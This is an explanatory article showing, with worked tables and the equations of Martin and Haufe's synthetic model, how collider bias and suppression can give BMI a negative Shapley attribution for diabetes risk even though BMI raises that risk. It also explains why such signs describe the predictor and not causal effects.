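# Misreading negative feature attributions as causal effects: the case of BMI and diabetes risk

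## What a signed attribution is, and what a collider does

Feature attribution methods explain each prediction a model makes by giving every input, or feature, a signed number called its attribution. In a model that predicts type 2 diabetes, body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) can have a negative attribution for patients whose BMI is high. A reader who takes the minus sign to mean "lowers the risk" will conclude that weight protects against diabetes, when doctors know that excess weight raises the risk.

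Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, produced a chart with a negative attribution for BMI from synthetic data built so that a higher BMI raises the risk of diabetes. Their arithmetic is correct, and a better model would not remove the minus sign. The explanation for the sign draws on the game theory behind the score and on a statistical effect found in hospital records in the 1940s.

### The Shapley value

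The attributions in that chart are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn something jointly and have to divide it. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. If the players join one at a time in a random order, this is how much the total changes, on average, when that player joins.

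One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a pair of left and right gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove sells for nothing. Suppose one person owns a left glove and two people each own a right one. A glove adds a dollar or nothing depending on who has already arrived, and each owner's value is the average of what her glove adds over the six possible orders of arrival. The left-glove owner completes a pair unless she arrives first, so her value is 2/3 of a dollar. A right-glove owner completes a pair only if she arrives after the left-glove owner and before the other right-glove owner, which happens in one order out of six, so her value is 1/6 of a dollar.

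In a predictive model the features take the place of the players. Let Y be the target, for instance diabetes (1 for yes, 0 for no), let X be the feature under study, and let S be a set of other features whose values are already known. S is the context. The contribution of X in context S is

I_S(X) = E[Y | X, S] − E[Y | S]

where E[Y | S], the conditional expectation, is the average of Y among cases that share the known values. For a yes-or-no target this is the probability of a yes among those cases. I_S(X) is therefore the change in the predicted probability when someone who already knew S learns X as well. The Shapley value is a weighted average of this change over all contexts:

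φ(X) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · I_S(X)

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the context, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves X out, including the empty set.

The weight in square brackets is the probability that exactly the features in S come before X in a random ordering. The features before X can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, out of n! orderings. With two features, X comes first half the time, so the empty context and the context of the other feature each get a weight of 1/2. With three features X, G and H, there are six orderings. X comes first in two, last in two, and between G and H in the other two, one with each feature first. The weights are therefore 1/3 for the empty context, 1/3 for G and H together, and 1/6 each for G alone and H alone. Two thirds of the weight falls on contexts where at least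 one other feature is already known, and negative contributions there can outweigh a positive contribution from X on its own.

The conditional expectation appears in the formula because no predictor that uses the same features can do better on average. Fix the known values s and let the forecast be some number c. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − c)² | S = s] = Var(Y | S = s) + (E[Y | S = s] − c)²

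The choice of c affects only the last term, which vanishes when c equals the conditional expectation. The same value minimizes cross-entropy, the usual training loss for yes-or-no targets. If p is the true probability of a yes among these cases, the expected loss is −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c), which is smallest at c = p. A model trained well on enough data will come close to the conditional expectation, so a surprising sign in I_S(X) is not evidence that the model was trained badly.

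Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use in machine learning under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They defined a feature's SHAP value as the change in the expected model prediction when the feature becomes known, averaged over all orderings of the features. They take the expectation of the model's output f, whereas Martin and Haufe take the expectation of the target Y. The two versions agree if f is the best possible predictor, E[Y | all features], because averaging it over the unknown features given the known features S yields E[Y | S]. Much software instead draws the unknown features from the whole population regardless of the known ones, which gives marginal Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that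 these in general match conditional Shapley values only when the features are independent.

The Shapley values of all the features add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up a prediction satisfies this property and two further conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets zero. The second, consistency, is that a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. If these conditions define fairness, the Shapley value is the only fair way to divide the credit. But the conditions do not concern how the features came to have their values, so the theorem does not support a causal reading of the sign.

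### Two senses of "negative"

A minus sign on one patient's score is a comparison with an average. The linear model shows this most plainly. If the prediction is a weighted sum of independent features plus a constant, Lundberg and Lee's formula for the attribution of a feature with weight w is

φ = w(x − mean of x)

Take w = 0.01 for BMI, so that each extra unit of BMI adds one percentage point to the predicted risk, and let the average BMI be 25. A patient with a BMI of 20 gets 0.01 × (20 − 25) = −0.05, and a patient with a BMI of 32 gets +0.07. The lean patient's score is negative in a model where BMI raises the prediction for everybody. All the minus sign means is that this BMI puts the prediction below where an average BMI would have put it. (The scores add up only if the starting point is the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee print the model's constant term instead, which is the same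 thing only when the averages of the features cancel out, for example when each is zero.)

Martin and Haufe call a feature's relevance positive when, across patients, high values go with positive attributions, and negative when high values go with negative attributions and low values with positive ones. In the linear model, negative relevance means a negative w. The BMI chart shows negative relevance, since heavy patients have negative attributions and lean patients have positive ones, and averages do not explain this pattern.

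The beeswarm plot is the usual way to display such patterns. Each feature has a row, and each case adds one dot to every row. The dot's horizontal position shows the attribution, with zero in the middle, and its colour shows the value of the feature, by default red for high and blue for low. Dots pile up where many cases have similar attributions. Red dots on the right and blue dots on the left mean positive relevance, and the reverse means negative relevance. Colours can also mix within a row, because two patients with the same BMI can get different attributions if their other features differ.

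The beeswarm plot page in SHAP's documentation uses a model that predicts whether people in the 1990s earned more than $50,000. Age is the most important feature on average, and according to the page, the blue dots show that young people are less likely to earn that much. This is an association, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a causal effect, because nobody can change a person's age to raise their pay. Doctors and patients do try to change BMI, so it is easy to read its attributions as causal effects.

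By default, the software ranks the plot's rows by average absolute attribution, so a feature's place near the top doesn't show the sign of its attributions. The horizontal axis isn't always in units of probability. In the documentation's example of SHAP's scatter plot, which uses the same kind of income model, the units are log-odds.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Whether negative relevance reflects a real protective effect depends on the process that generated the data. Researchers draw this process as a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The underlying structural causal model has one equation per variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and random noise.

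A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. A path can carry a statistical association from one end to the other if it is open, but not if it is blocked. The arrows at a variable in the middle of a path can be arranged in three ways.

| Arrangement | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain → wet road → skidding | open | blocked |
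| Fork | falling barometer ← low air pressure → storm | open | blocked |
| Collider | coin A → bell ← coin B | blocked | open |

In a chain or a fork, knowing the value of the middle variable blocks the path between the other two, as most people expect. If rain causes skids only by wetting the road, a driver who knows the road is wet can't forecast a skid any better by learning that it rained. Similarly, a sailor who knows the air pressure can't forecast a storm any better by checking the barometer. A collider is a variable into which both neighbouring arrows point, and knowing its value opens the path instead.

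Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Collider scope* with two coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin lands heads. If the coins are fair, then before anyone hears the bell, coin B has a 1/2 chance of being heads whatever coin A shows. A ring rules out two tails and leaves three equally likely outcomes. Coin B is heads in two of them, so its chance of being heads rises to 2/3. If coin A then turns out to be tails, coin B must be heads. If coin A is heads, the chance for coin B drops back to 1/2. Among tosses that ring the bell, coin B is therefore less likely to be heads when coin A is heads, though neither coin influences the other.

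This is collider bias, an association between two variables that arises from holding their common effect fixed. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal graphs, made the same pattern familiar in artificial intelligence as "explaining away". If coin A landed heads, that explains the bell, so the bell is no longer a reason to suspect that coin B landed heads. Holding an effect of the collider fixed can also open the path. If a dog usually barks at the bell, someone who hears only the dog can make the same inference, but less strongly.

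Statisticians trace the observation to hospital records. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, Berkson (1946) considered whether gallbladder disease might cause diabetes. Either condition could bring a person to the clinic, so a study of clinic patients held a common effect of the two fixed. According to *Admission rate bias*, an entry in the online Catalog of Bias, the epidemiologist David Sackett later checked the effect with interviews. In a random sample of the general population, respiratory and locomotor disease were practically unrelated, with relative odds of 1.06. Among those in the sample who had been in hospital in the previous six months, the relative odds were 4.06.

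Sackett's association is positive, whereas the one between the coins is negative. Both fit one rule. If two causes are independent in the population, the odds ratio between them among the selected cases is

(p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

where p₁₁ is the chance of selection with both causes present, p₀₀ the chance with neither, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ the chances with only one. The bell never rings for two tails, so p₀₀ is zero and the odds ratio is zero, the strongest negative association possible. In a hospital the ratio exceeds 1 if two diseases together raise the chance of admission by more than the product of their separate effects. The direction of collider bias therefore depends on how the two causes combine, and a reader cannot take it for granted.

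The choice of comparison group can even reverse the direction of an association. Catalog of Bias describes two analyses of hospital data on children, which tested earlier evidence that suggested malaria raises the risk of salmonella infection. Malaria looked protective when the controls were uninfected children, with an odds ratio of 0.4, but harmful when the controls were children with some other bacterial infection, with an odds ratio of 1.9.

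### From the bell to a negative attribution

The coins are enough to produce a misleading Shapley value. Suppose a model predicts whether coin B is heads from two features, coin A and the bell, and suppose it is a perfect model in the sense that it always gives the correct conditional probability. Take a toss where the bell rings and coin A is heads. With nothing else known, coin A contributes 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. In the context of the bell it contributes 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. Each context has a weight of 1/2, so the attribution to coin A is −1/12. The same calculation for the other possible cases gives:

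| Case | How often | Predicted chance that B is heads | Attribution to coin A | Attribution to the bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell rings, A heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/12 | +1/12 |
| Bell rings, A tails | 1/4 | 1 | +1/6 | +1/3 |
| No bell, A tails | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

In every row, the two attributions add up to the prediction minus 1/2, as efficiency requires. On a beeswarm plot with heads in red and tails in blue, all the red dots for coin A would lie to the left of zero, and the blue dots would lie at zero or to the right. Coin A therefore has negative relevance for the coin being predicted, even though the two coins are independent.

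An intervention distinguishes this pattern from a causal one. Pearl's notation do(X = x) means setting the variable X to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it; in the graph, all arrows into X disappear. Someone who rings the bell by hand performs do(bell = ringing). The sound is then no evidence about either coin, and coin B has a 1/2 chance of heads whether coin A shows heads or tails. Setting coin A to heads by hand, do(A = heads), also leaves coin B with a 1/2 chance of heads. Similarly, a low barometer reading is associated with storms, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

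A statement that X "goes with" Y can refer to any of three relations. The marginal association compares E[Y | X] with E[Y], when nothing else is known. The association in context compares E[Y | X, S] with E[Y | S]. The causal effect compares E[Y | do(X = x)] for different values of x; it is a total effect if everything downstream of X can change in response. For the barometer and the storm, the marginal association is strong, but the association in the context of air pressure and the causal effect are both zero. For the coins, only the association in context differs from zero.

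In Simpson's paradox, an association that holds in a whole population has the opposite sign in every subgroup. Pearl and Glymour use the paradox to introduce causal inference in *Causal Inference in Statistics*. An analyst cannot tell from the figures alone whether the population or the subgroups give the better guide to cause and effect. The analyst gets a biased answer by ignoring the variable that defines the subgroups if it is the middle of a fork, or by adjusting for it if it is a collider.

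The Shapley formula averages the marginal association with the associations in every context, and it contains no do() operator. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat attribution and causal effect as separate quantities, and list confusing them among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. In Martin and Haufe's example, BMI's marginal association with diabetes and its causal effect on diabetes are both positive. Its negative attribution comes from contexts in which the patient's blood sugar is already known.

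## How BMI comes to get a negative attribution

The table below shows the effect without any modelling, using invented figures chosen for easy arithmetic. It sorts 1,000 people with a high BMI and 1,000 with a normal BMI by whether they have diabetes and whether a blood test finds high glucose. "Low" glucose means "not high".

| | Diabetes, high glucose | Diabetes, low glucose | No diabetes, high glucose | No diabetes, low glucose |
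|---|---|---|---|---|
| High BMI | 190 | 10 | 400 | 400 |
| Normal BMI | 95 | 5 | 18 | 882 |

In this table, 20% of people with high BMI have diabetes, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose the two groups differ in no other relevant way, so that this difference is the causal effect of BMI. In both groups, 95% of diabetics have high glucose. Among people without diabetes, 50% of those with high BMI have high glucose, compared with 2% of the others. Diabetes and high BMI are therefore both causes of high glucose here, just as the ringing bell had two causes.

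Among the 703 people with high glucose, 190 of the 590 heavy people have diabetes (32.2%), compared with 95 of the 113 with a normal BMI (84.1%). A high reading gives a doctor more reason to suspect diabetes in the leaner patient, because hardly anything else in the table produces a high reading at a normal BMI, while a heavy patient's weight alone may explain it.

Consider a heavy patient with high glucose, and a model whose predictions match these rates exactly. With neither feature known, the prediction is 300/2,000 = 0.150. BMI alone moves it to 0.200, glucose alone moves it to 285/703 = 0.405, and the two together give 0.322. The conditional Shapley values are:

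BMI: ½(0.200 − 0.150) + ½(0.322 − 0.405) = −0.017

Glucose: ½(0.405 − 0.150) + ½(0.322 − 0.200) = +0.189

They add up to 0.172, the difference between 0.322 and 0.150. BMI raises the prediction by 5 percentage points if it comes first and lowers it by about 8 if it comes second, so its average contribution is slightly negative. The same steps for the other patients give:

| Patient | Number | Predicted risk | Attribution to BMI | Attribution to glucose |
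|---|---|---|---|---|
| High BMI, high glucose | 590 | 0.322 | −0.017 | +0.189 |
| High BMI, low glucose | 410 | 0.024 | +0.031 | −0.157 |
| Normal BMI, high glucose | 113 | 0.841 | +0.193 | +0.498 |
| Normal BMI, low glucose | 887 | 0.006 | −0.028 | −0.116 |

(Marginal Shapley values for the same four patients would be different numbers.)

The sign of BMI's attribution depends on the patient's glucose. Among patients with high glucose, BMI has negative relevance, with attributions of −0.017 for heavy patients and +0.193 for the others. Among patients with low glucose, it has positive relevance, because diabetes is unlikely whether or not they are heavy, but heavy patients still have the higher rate. The average attribution to BMI over all 1,000 heavy patients is +0.003, so a chart of average signed attributions would show BMI near zero. The table is not a case of Simpson's paradox, since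 the association reverses in only one of the two glucose groups.

*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) gives a formula that separates the real effect from the bias when one variable causes another and both cause a third. At a fixed level of the third variable, the odds ratio between the first two equals their odds ratio in the whole population times a bias factor. This factor is the ratio from the hospital example, (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁), except that p is now the chance of a given glucose result. The first subscript stands for high BMI and the second for diabetes.

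In the table, the odds ratio in the whole population is (200/800) / (100/900) = 2.25. At high glucose, the bias factor is (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.50 × 0.95) = 0.04, which lowers the odds ratio to 0.09. At low glucose, the factor is (0.05 × 0.98) / (0.50 × 0.05) = 1.96, which raises it to 4.41. Both results include the real effect of 2.25, but among patients with high glucose the bias is strong enough to reverse its direction.

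Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if each cause raises the chance of the common effect whatever the value of the other cause, the bias is negative for at least one level of that effect. The table is a borderline case because BMI makes no difference to glucose among diabetics, but the bias is still negative at high glucose.

The second route to high glucose has to be stronger to make BMI's attribution negative than to reverse its association with diabetes. The two 95% figures cancel, so the bias factor at high glucose is 2% divided by the share of heavy people without diabetes who have a high reading. The association at high glucose reverses once that share passes 4.5%. The attribution turns negative only at about 12%, because half of the Shapley weight falls on the empty context, where a high BMI raises the predicted risk. At a share of 5%, heavy patients with high glucose are slightly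 less likely to have diabetes than other patients with high glucose (82.6% against 84.1%), but their BMI attribution is still +0.023.

### The published model

Martin and Haufe's example has continuous measurements and one more feature. Its variables are BMI (B), type 2 diabetes (Y), average blood sugar (H) and blood glucose at the time of the test (G). The appendix to the March 2026 version of their paper gives the full structural causal model:

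B = U_B, with U_B ~ N(25, 5²)

Y ~ Bernoulli(σ(−2 + 0.1(B − 25)))

H = 5 + 10Y + 0.01B² + U_H, with U_H ~ N(0, 1)

G = 90 + 20Y + 30σ(−0.5(H − 5)) + B + U_G, with U_G ~ N(0, 5²)

N(25, 5²) is a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 5, and the U terms are independent noise. Bernoulli(p) is a yes-or-no draw with probability p of a yes. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), into the probability p. The risk of diabetes is therefore 11.9% at a BMI of 25 and 18.2% at a BMI of 30, and it averages about 13% over the population.

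In the causal graph, BMI has arrows to the other three variables, diabetes has arrows to H and G, and H has an arrow to G. The two blood measurements, H and G, are therefore colliders between BMI and diabetes. Holding either fixed leaves the direct path from BMI to diabetes open and also opens other paths between the two.

For each set of features, Martin and Haufe trained gradient-boosted decision trees on three million simulated patients, and they plotted the attributions for 10,000 new ones. With the weights for three features, BMI's attribution is:

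φ(B) = ⅓ I_∅(B) + ⅙ I_G(B) + ⅙ I_H(B) + ⅓ I_{G,H}(B)

They also plotted some of these terms separately. The first, with nothing else known, rises with BMI, as a doctor would expect. They plotted the second as a heatmap over BMI and glucose, which shows that within a certain range of glucose values, a high BMI contributes negatively and a low BMI positively. They found similar behaviour for average blood sugar. The four terms average to the negative relevance on the beeswarm plot.

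Exchanging the roles of the two features gives a different picture. In the context of BMI, glucose keeps its positive relevance, and its contribution depends on the BMI. BMI accounts for some of the variation in glucose, and with that part removed, the reading is a sharper sign of diabetes. BMI is in this sense a suppressor: it helps prediction partly by cleaning up another feature. (Martin and Haufe's own alternative, the cc-Shapley value, gives BMI positive relevance on the same data.)

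### The log-odds of diabetes

The equations are simple enough that we can derive the reversal exactly. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of diabetes after a measurement equal the log-odds before it plus the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability density of the measurement among people with diabetes divided by its density among people without diabetes.

Before any blood test, the log-odds are −2 + 0.1(B − 25), which rise by 0.1 for each unit of BMI. Now add H. In people without diabetes, H is normally distributed around m = 5 + 0.01B² with a standard deviation of 1. Diabetes moves the centre up to m + 10. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

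½(H − m)² − ½(H − m − 10)² = 10(H − m) − 50 = 10(H − 10 − 0.01B²)

so the log-odds given BMI and H are

−2 + 0.1(B − 25) + 10(H − 10 − 0.01B²)

With H fixed, the slope in B is 0.1 − 0.2B. The 0.1 is the real, positive effect of BMI, but at a BMI of 25 the other term is −5, so the slope is −4.9.

Glucose adds a similar term. Diabetes raises G by 20 and the noise has a variance of 25, so the same algebra gives 0.8(G − 100 − B − 30σ(−0.5(H − 5))), which lowers the slope in B by another 0.8.

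| Known besides BMI | Slope of the log-odds in BMI | Slope at a BMI of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| G | about −0.7 | about −0.7 |
| H | 0.1 − 0.2B | −4.9 |
| G and H | −0.7 − 0.2B | −5.7 |

The entry for G alone omits the small term through which H affects G. Including that term makes the slope near a BMI of 25 somewhat less steep, but it remains negative.

Two patients have BMIs of 25 and 30 and the same average blood sugar, H = 18. Before the test, the patient with a BMI of 30 had the higher risk of diabetes. After the test, the log-odds of diabetes are −2 + 17.5 = +15.5 for the patient with a BMI of 25, which is near certainty, and −1.5 − 10 = −11.5 for the patient with a BMI of 30, or about one chance in 100,000.

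BMI gets a negative attribution because, in this model, healthy people have more sugar in their blood the heavier they are. At a BMI of 25, H averages 11.25 without diabetes and 21.25 with it, so a reading of 18 is closer to the diabetic average. At a BMI of 30, the averages are 14 and 24, so the same reading is closer to the healthy average. The higher BMI accounts for more of the sugar and leaves less for diabetes to account for. This makes the reading weaker evidence of diabetes, but it doesn't mean that the extra weight protects anyone.

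Both of these patients are unusual, since 18 is more than three standard deviations from either average for their BMI. Most readings of 18 in the model come from healthy people with a BMI in the mid-thirties and from diabetics with a BMI of around 19. Averaging numerically over the equations gives about a 38% chance of diabetes for a patient with H = 18 and no other information. Knowing the patient's BMI then removes almost all the remaining uncertainty, but in the "wrong" direction, because the heavy patients with this reading are mostly the healthy ones.

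One such patient might be a person without diabetes who has a BMI of 36 and blood values close to the average for that BMI (H = 18, G = 126). BMI raises the predicted risk by 0.16 when it is added first. It lowers the risk by about 0.11 when added after G, by 0.38 after H, and by 0.33 after both. The sum of these contributions, weighted by ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓, is a BMI attribution of about −0.14. A person with diabetes who has a BMI of 17 and nearly the same blood values (H = 18, G = 127) gets a BMI attribution of about +0.4.

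Many heavy patients do not get a negative BMI attribution. Someone with a BMI of 30, no diabetes, H = 14 and G = 120 has a BMI attribution of about +0.02. An H of 14 nearly rules out diabetes before BMI is considered, so BMI adds nothing there, and its positive contribution in the empty context makes the attribution positive. Negative attributions come from patients whose blood results leave doubt about whether they have diabetes. This also explains why the glucose heatmap shows the reversal only in a middle range, because the prediction is already close to 0 or 1 at very low or very high readings.

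### When a positive correlation gives a negative coefficient

In linear regression, three correlations are enough to predict a reversal. Let X be the feature under study, Z the other feature and Y the target, all rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write r for a correlation. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, give the standard formula for the coefficient of X when Z is also in the regression:

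β = [r(X,Y) − r(X,Z) × r(Y,Z)] / [1 − r(X,Z)²]

The denominator is positive, so the numerator decides the sign. If all three correlations are positive, the coefficient of X turns negative when

r(X,Z) × r(Y,Z) > r(X,Y)

In one numerical example, X has a correlation of 0.10 with the target and 0.60 with Z, and Z has a correlation of 0.44 with the target. The product of 0.60 and 0.44 is 0.264, which exceeds 0.10, so the coefficient of X is negative, at (0.10 − 0.264)/0.64 = −0.26. Adding X to the regression also raises the coefficient of Z from 0.44 to 0.59. Statisticians call this negative suppression. It is most likely to affect weak risk factors, particularly those closely related to a strong predictor.

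Negative relevance again takes more than a negative coefficient. If the variables are jointly normal and X and Z are the only features, the covariance between X and its Shapley value works out as

r(X,Y) − ½ r(X,Z) × r(Y,Z)

The product therefore has to exceed twice r(X,Y). It does in Nickerson and Brown's case, where the product is 0.264 and twice r(X,Y) is 0.20. Martin and Haufe's model is not linear, but its correlations give an idea of how extreme it is. They are about 0.16 between BMI and diabetes, 0.66 between BMI and H, and 0.81 between diabetes and H. The product of the last two is about 0.53, more than three times the correlation between BMI and diabetes.

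Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, uses path diagrams to connect correlations like these to causes. Suppose X affects Y with strength a, X affects Z with strength b, and Y affects Z with strength c. A correlation is then the sum, over all open paths, of the product of the strengths along each path:

r(X,Y) = a

r(X,Z) = b + ac

r(Y,Z) = c + ab

Strengths of a = 0.10, b = 0.56 and c = 0.38 reproduce Nickerson and Brown's three correlations almost exactly. With these strengths, a regression on X and Z would give X a coefficient of −0.26, although its true effect on the target is +0.10. Pearl points out that in a linear model the association is the same at every level of Z, so the reversal applies to all patients, unlike the reversals in the table of 2,000 patients and in the published model.

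A feature can even get a negative coefficient without being related to the target at all. With the same 0.44 and 0.60 but a correlation of zero between X and Y, Nickerson and Brown obtain −0.41 for X. Martin and Haufe have a medical counterpart, in which a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test. The carbohydrates (C, in grams) raise the reading but have no connection with diabetes:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

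With noise of standard deviation 10, each extra gram of carbohydrate lowers the log-odds of diabetes by 0.16 for a given glucose reading, and C has negative relevance on the beeswarm plot. Few readers would conclude that a large breakfast prevents diabetes, but the same mistake is easier to make with BMI, which could plausibly have a lasting effect on health. For BMI's attribution to be negative, the bias must also outweigh a real effect in the opposite direction.

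The formula for β contains no causal information, so a different causal graph can produce the same reversal. In *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) simulated 1,000 men to study whether low birth weight leads to high blood pressure in adulthood. Birth weight had a correlation of 0.11 with blood pressure and 0.52 with current weight, and current weight had a correlation of 0.50 with blood pressure. The product of the last two correlations, 0.26, is well above 0.11. Each extra kilogram at birth went with blood pressure 1.9 mmHg higher when birth weight was the only predictor, but 3.7 mmHg lower when current weight was added to the regression.

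Current weight may be a collider here, but it may instead be the middle of a chain from birth weight to blood pressure, or share an unmeasured cause with birth weight. Tu and colleagues argue that researchers cannot use the data to tell these causal graphs apart, and that they must rely on biological and clinical knowledge to decide whether to adjust for current weight.

### What is artificial about the example

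Martin and Haufe describe their BMI model as "entirely hand-crafted", and its blood values are not realistic. They give no unit for H, the average blood sugar, but it is about 11 for a healthy person with a BMI of 25 in the model. Doctors usually measure average blood sugar as the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, and they diagnose diabetes from 6.5%. The usual threshold for fasting glucose is 7 millimoles per litre. On either scale, the typical healthy person in the model would count as diabetic. The equation for G is also odd, since a higher average blood sugar slightly lowers current glucose, but this hardly matters because the term adds only a little over one unit to a typical healthy person's reading of about 116.

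Two other choices do matter. The first is that BMI raises blood sugar in people who do not have diabetes, through the term 0.01B² in H and the term B in G. Without those two terms, the slope of the log-odds in BMI would be +0.1 in every context, and blood sugar would not be a collider between BMI and diabetes. (Whether it is one in real patients is a medical question.) The effect doesn't have to be large. Because H is so precise, a coefficient of 0.0002 instead of 0.01 would reduce the slope given H to zero at a BMI of 25, though a negative attribution would require a larger coefficient.

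The second choice is how precise H is. Diabetes raises H by ten times the standard deviation of the noise in H, so BMI and H together identify nearly everyone with diabetes, and each unit of H that BMI accounts for lowers the log-odds by 10. In real blood tests, the results of people with and without diabetes overlap more. If the noise in H had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, each such unit would lower the log-odds by only 0.4, and the slope given H at a BMI of 25 would be −0.1 instead of −4.9. Above a standard deviation of about 7, the slope would be positive again.

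## The view that the sign is right about the model

An attribution describes a predictor. The best predictor in Martin and Haufe's example lowers its output when BMI rises and the blood values stay the same, so an accurate attribution has to give BMI a negative sign. On this view the chart is correct, and the mistake is the reader's assumption that the sign also applies to the body. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues make the same distinction in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They say SHAP is useful for explaining what a model is doing, and call it "tempting" to go further and use it to decide which features to change in the world. One of them, Scott Lundberg, co-wrote the paper that introduced SHAP.

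### What BMI adds to the prediction

For the 703 patients with high glucose in the table of 2,000, adding BMI changes the predicted risk from 40.5% to 32.2% if they are heavy and to 84.1% if they are not. This reduces the group's expected squared error by about 15%, from 0.241 to 0.205.

Suppose a clinic can afford follow-up tests for 113 of these patients. It would find 95 cases of diabetes by testing the 113 with a normal BMI, but only about 36 by testing 113 heavy patients picked at random. A model that always raised its prediction with BMI would match medical knowledge about the sign, but a clinic that relied on it would test the wrong patients first.

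An auditor would also want to know that the sign is negative. Of the 285 diabetics with high glucose, 190 are heavy, and the model ranks all 190 below the patients with a normal BMI and the same test result. An explanation method that gave BMI a positive sign would hide this ranking.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

A fitted model needs a value for every input, so anyone who computes Shapley values has to decide what to put in for the features outside the context. If f is the model and x_S are the known values, the two usual choices are:

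conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with X_rest drawn from the whole population

With either choice, a feature's contribution is the change in v when we add the feature to the context. The heavy patient with high glucose shows how the choices differ.

When only BMI is known, the conditional average uses glucose readings from other heavy people, 59% of whom have high glucose, and gives 0.59 × 0.322 + 0.41 × 0.024 = 0.200. The marginal average uses readings from the whole population, 35% of whom have high glucose, and gives 0.129. When only glucose is known, the conditional average uses the BMIs of other people with high glucose, 84% of whom are heavy, and gives 0.405. The marginal average uses BMIs from the whole population, half of whom are heavy, and gives 0.5 × 0.322 + 0.5 × 0.841 = 0.581.

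| Known | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| BMI | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| Glucose | 0.405 | 0.581 |
| Both | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The marginal Shapley values are therefore:

BMI: ½(0.129 − 0.150) + ½(0.322 − 0.581) = −0.140

Glucose: ½(0.581 − 0.150) + ½(0.322 − 0.129) = +0.312

They add up to 0.172, as the conditional values did, but BMI's share is now about eight times as far below zero. Changing the averaging rule doesn't restore the positive sign. It removes the one positive contribution BMI had, because BMI now lowers the prediction even when it comes first. Under the conditional rule, a high BMI made high glucose more likely, and that pushed the prediction up. The marginal rule leaves glucose as it was. (For linear models, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) derives the same result: the marginal value keeps a feature's direct effect on the output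 and drops the indirect effect through other features.)

The other patients' attributions change as well:

| Patient | Conditional value for BMI | Marginal value for BMI | Marginal value for glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| High BMI, high glucose | −0.017 | −0.140 | +0.312 |
| High BMI, low glucose | +0.031 | −0.006 | −0.120 |
| Normal BMI, high glucose | +0.193 | +0.204 | +0.486 |
| Normal BMI, low glucose | −0.028 | +0.070 | −0.214 |

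Every heavy patient now has a negative BMI attribution, and everyone else has a positive one. The row for heavy patients with low glucose counts against the view that the sign is right about the model. Their predicted risk is 2.4%, and it would be 0.6% if the model received a normal BMI with the same glucose reading. A high BMI therefore raises the output at their glucose level, but its attribution is slightly negative because half of it comes from an average over other people's glucose readings. The sign summarises several comparisons, so even as a description of the model it may not hold for the one a patient cares about.

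In the published model the marginal values have an exact formula if the output is in log-odds. The log-odds of diabetes given all three features are a sum of one term in BMI, one in H and one in G, with no interactions. The marginal Shapley value of a feature in such a sum is its own term minus that term's average, which for BMI is

φ(B) = −0.7(B − 25) − 0.1(B² − 650)

The BMI attribution is −28.5 for a patient with a BMI of 30 and +28.5 for a patient with a BMI of 20, whatever their blood values. The sign changes at a BMI of about 25.4. On a beeswarm plot, the BMI row would run from red on the left to blue on the right, with no mixing of colours.

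### Intervening on an input

Software often labels marginal Shapley values "interventional", which sounds like a claim about treating patients. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, supply the reasoning behind the label. They distinguish a person's true features from the inputs that somebody feeds into the algorithm. Normally the two have the same values, but a user can type in a different BMI and leave the other fields alone. This cuts the BMI input off from the person's real BMI and from everything that goes with it. The average output after such a change is

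E[output | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

and the right-hand side is the marginal average. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output. Janzing and his co-authors say explicitly that they are not concerned with causal relations outside the computer, where the target may well be a cause of the features.

In the table of 2,000 patients, editing the BMI records and changing the patients' actual BMI have effects in opposite directions. The average prediction is 12.9% if the BMI field is overwritten with "high" in every record and 29.9% if it is overwritten with "normal". If the patients themselves all had a high BMI, 20% would have diabetes, and if they all had a normal BMI, 10% would.

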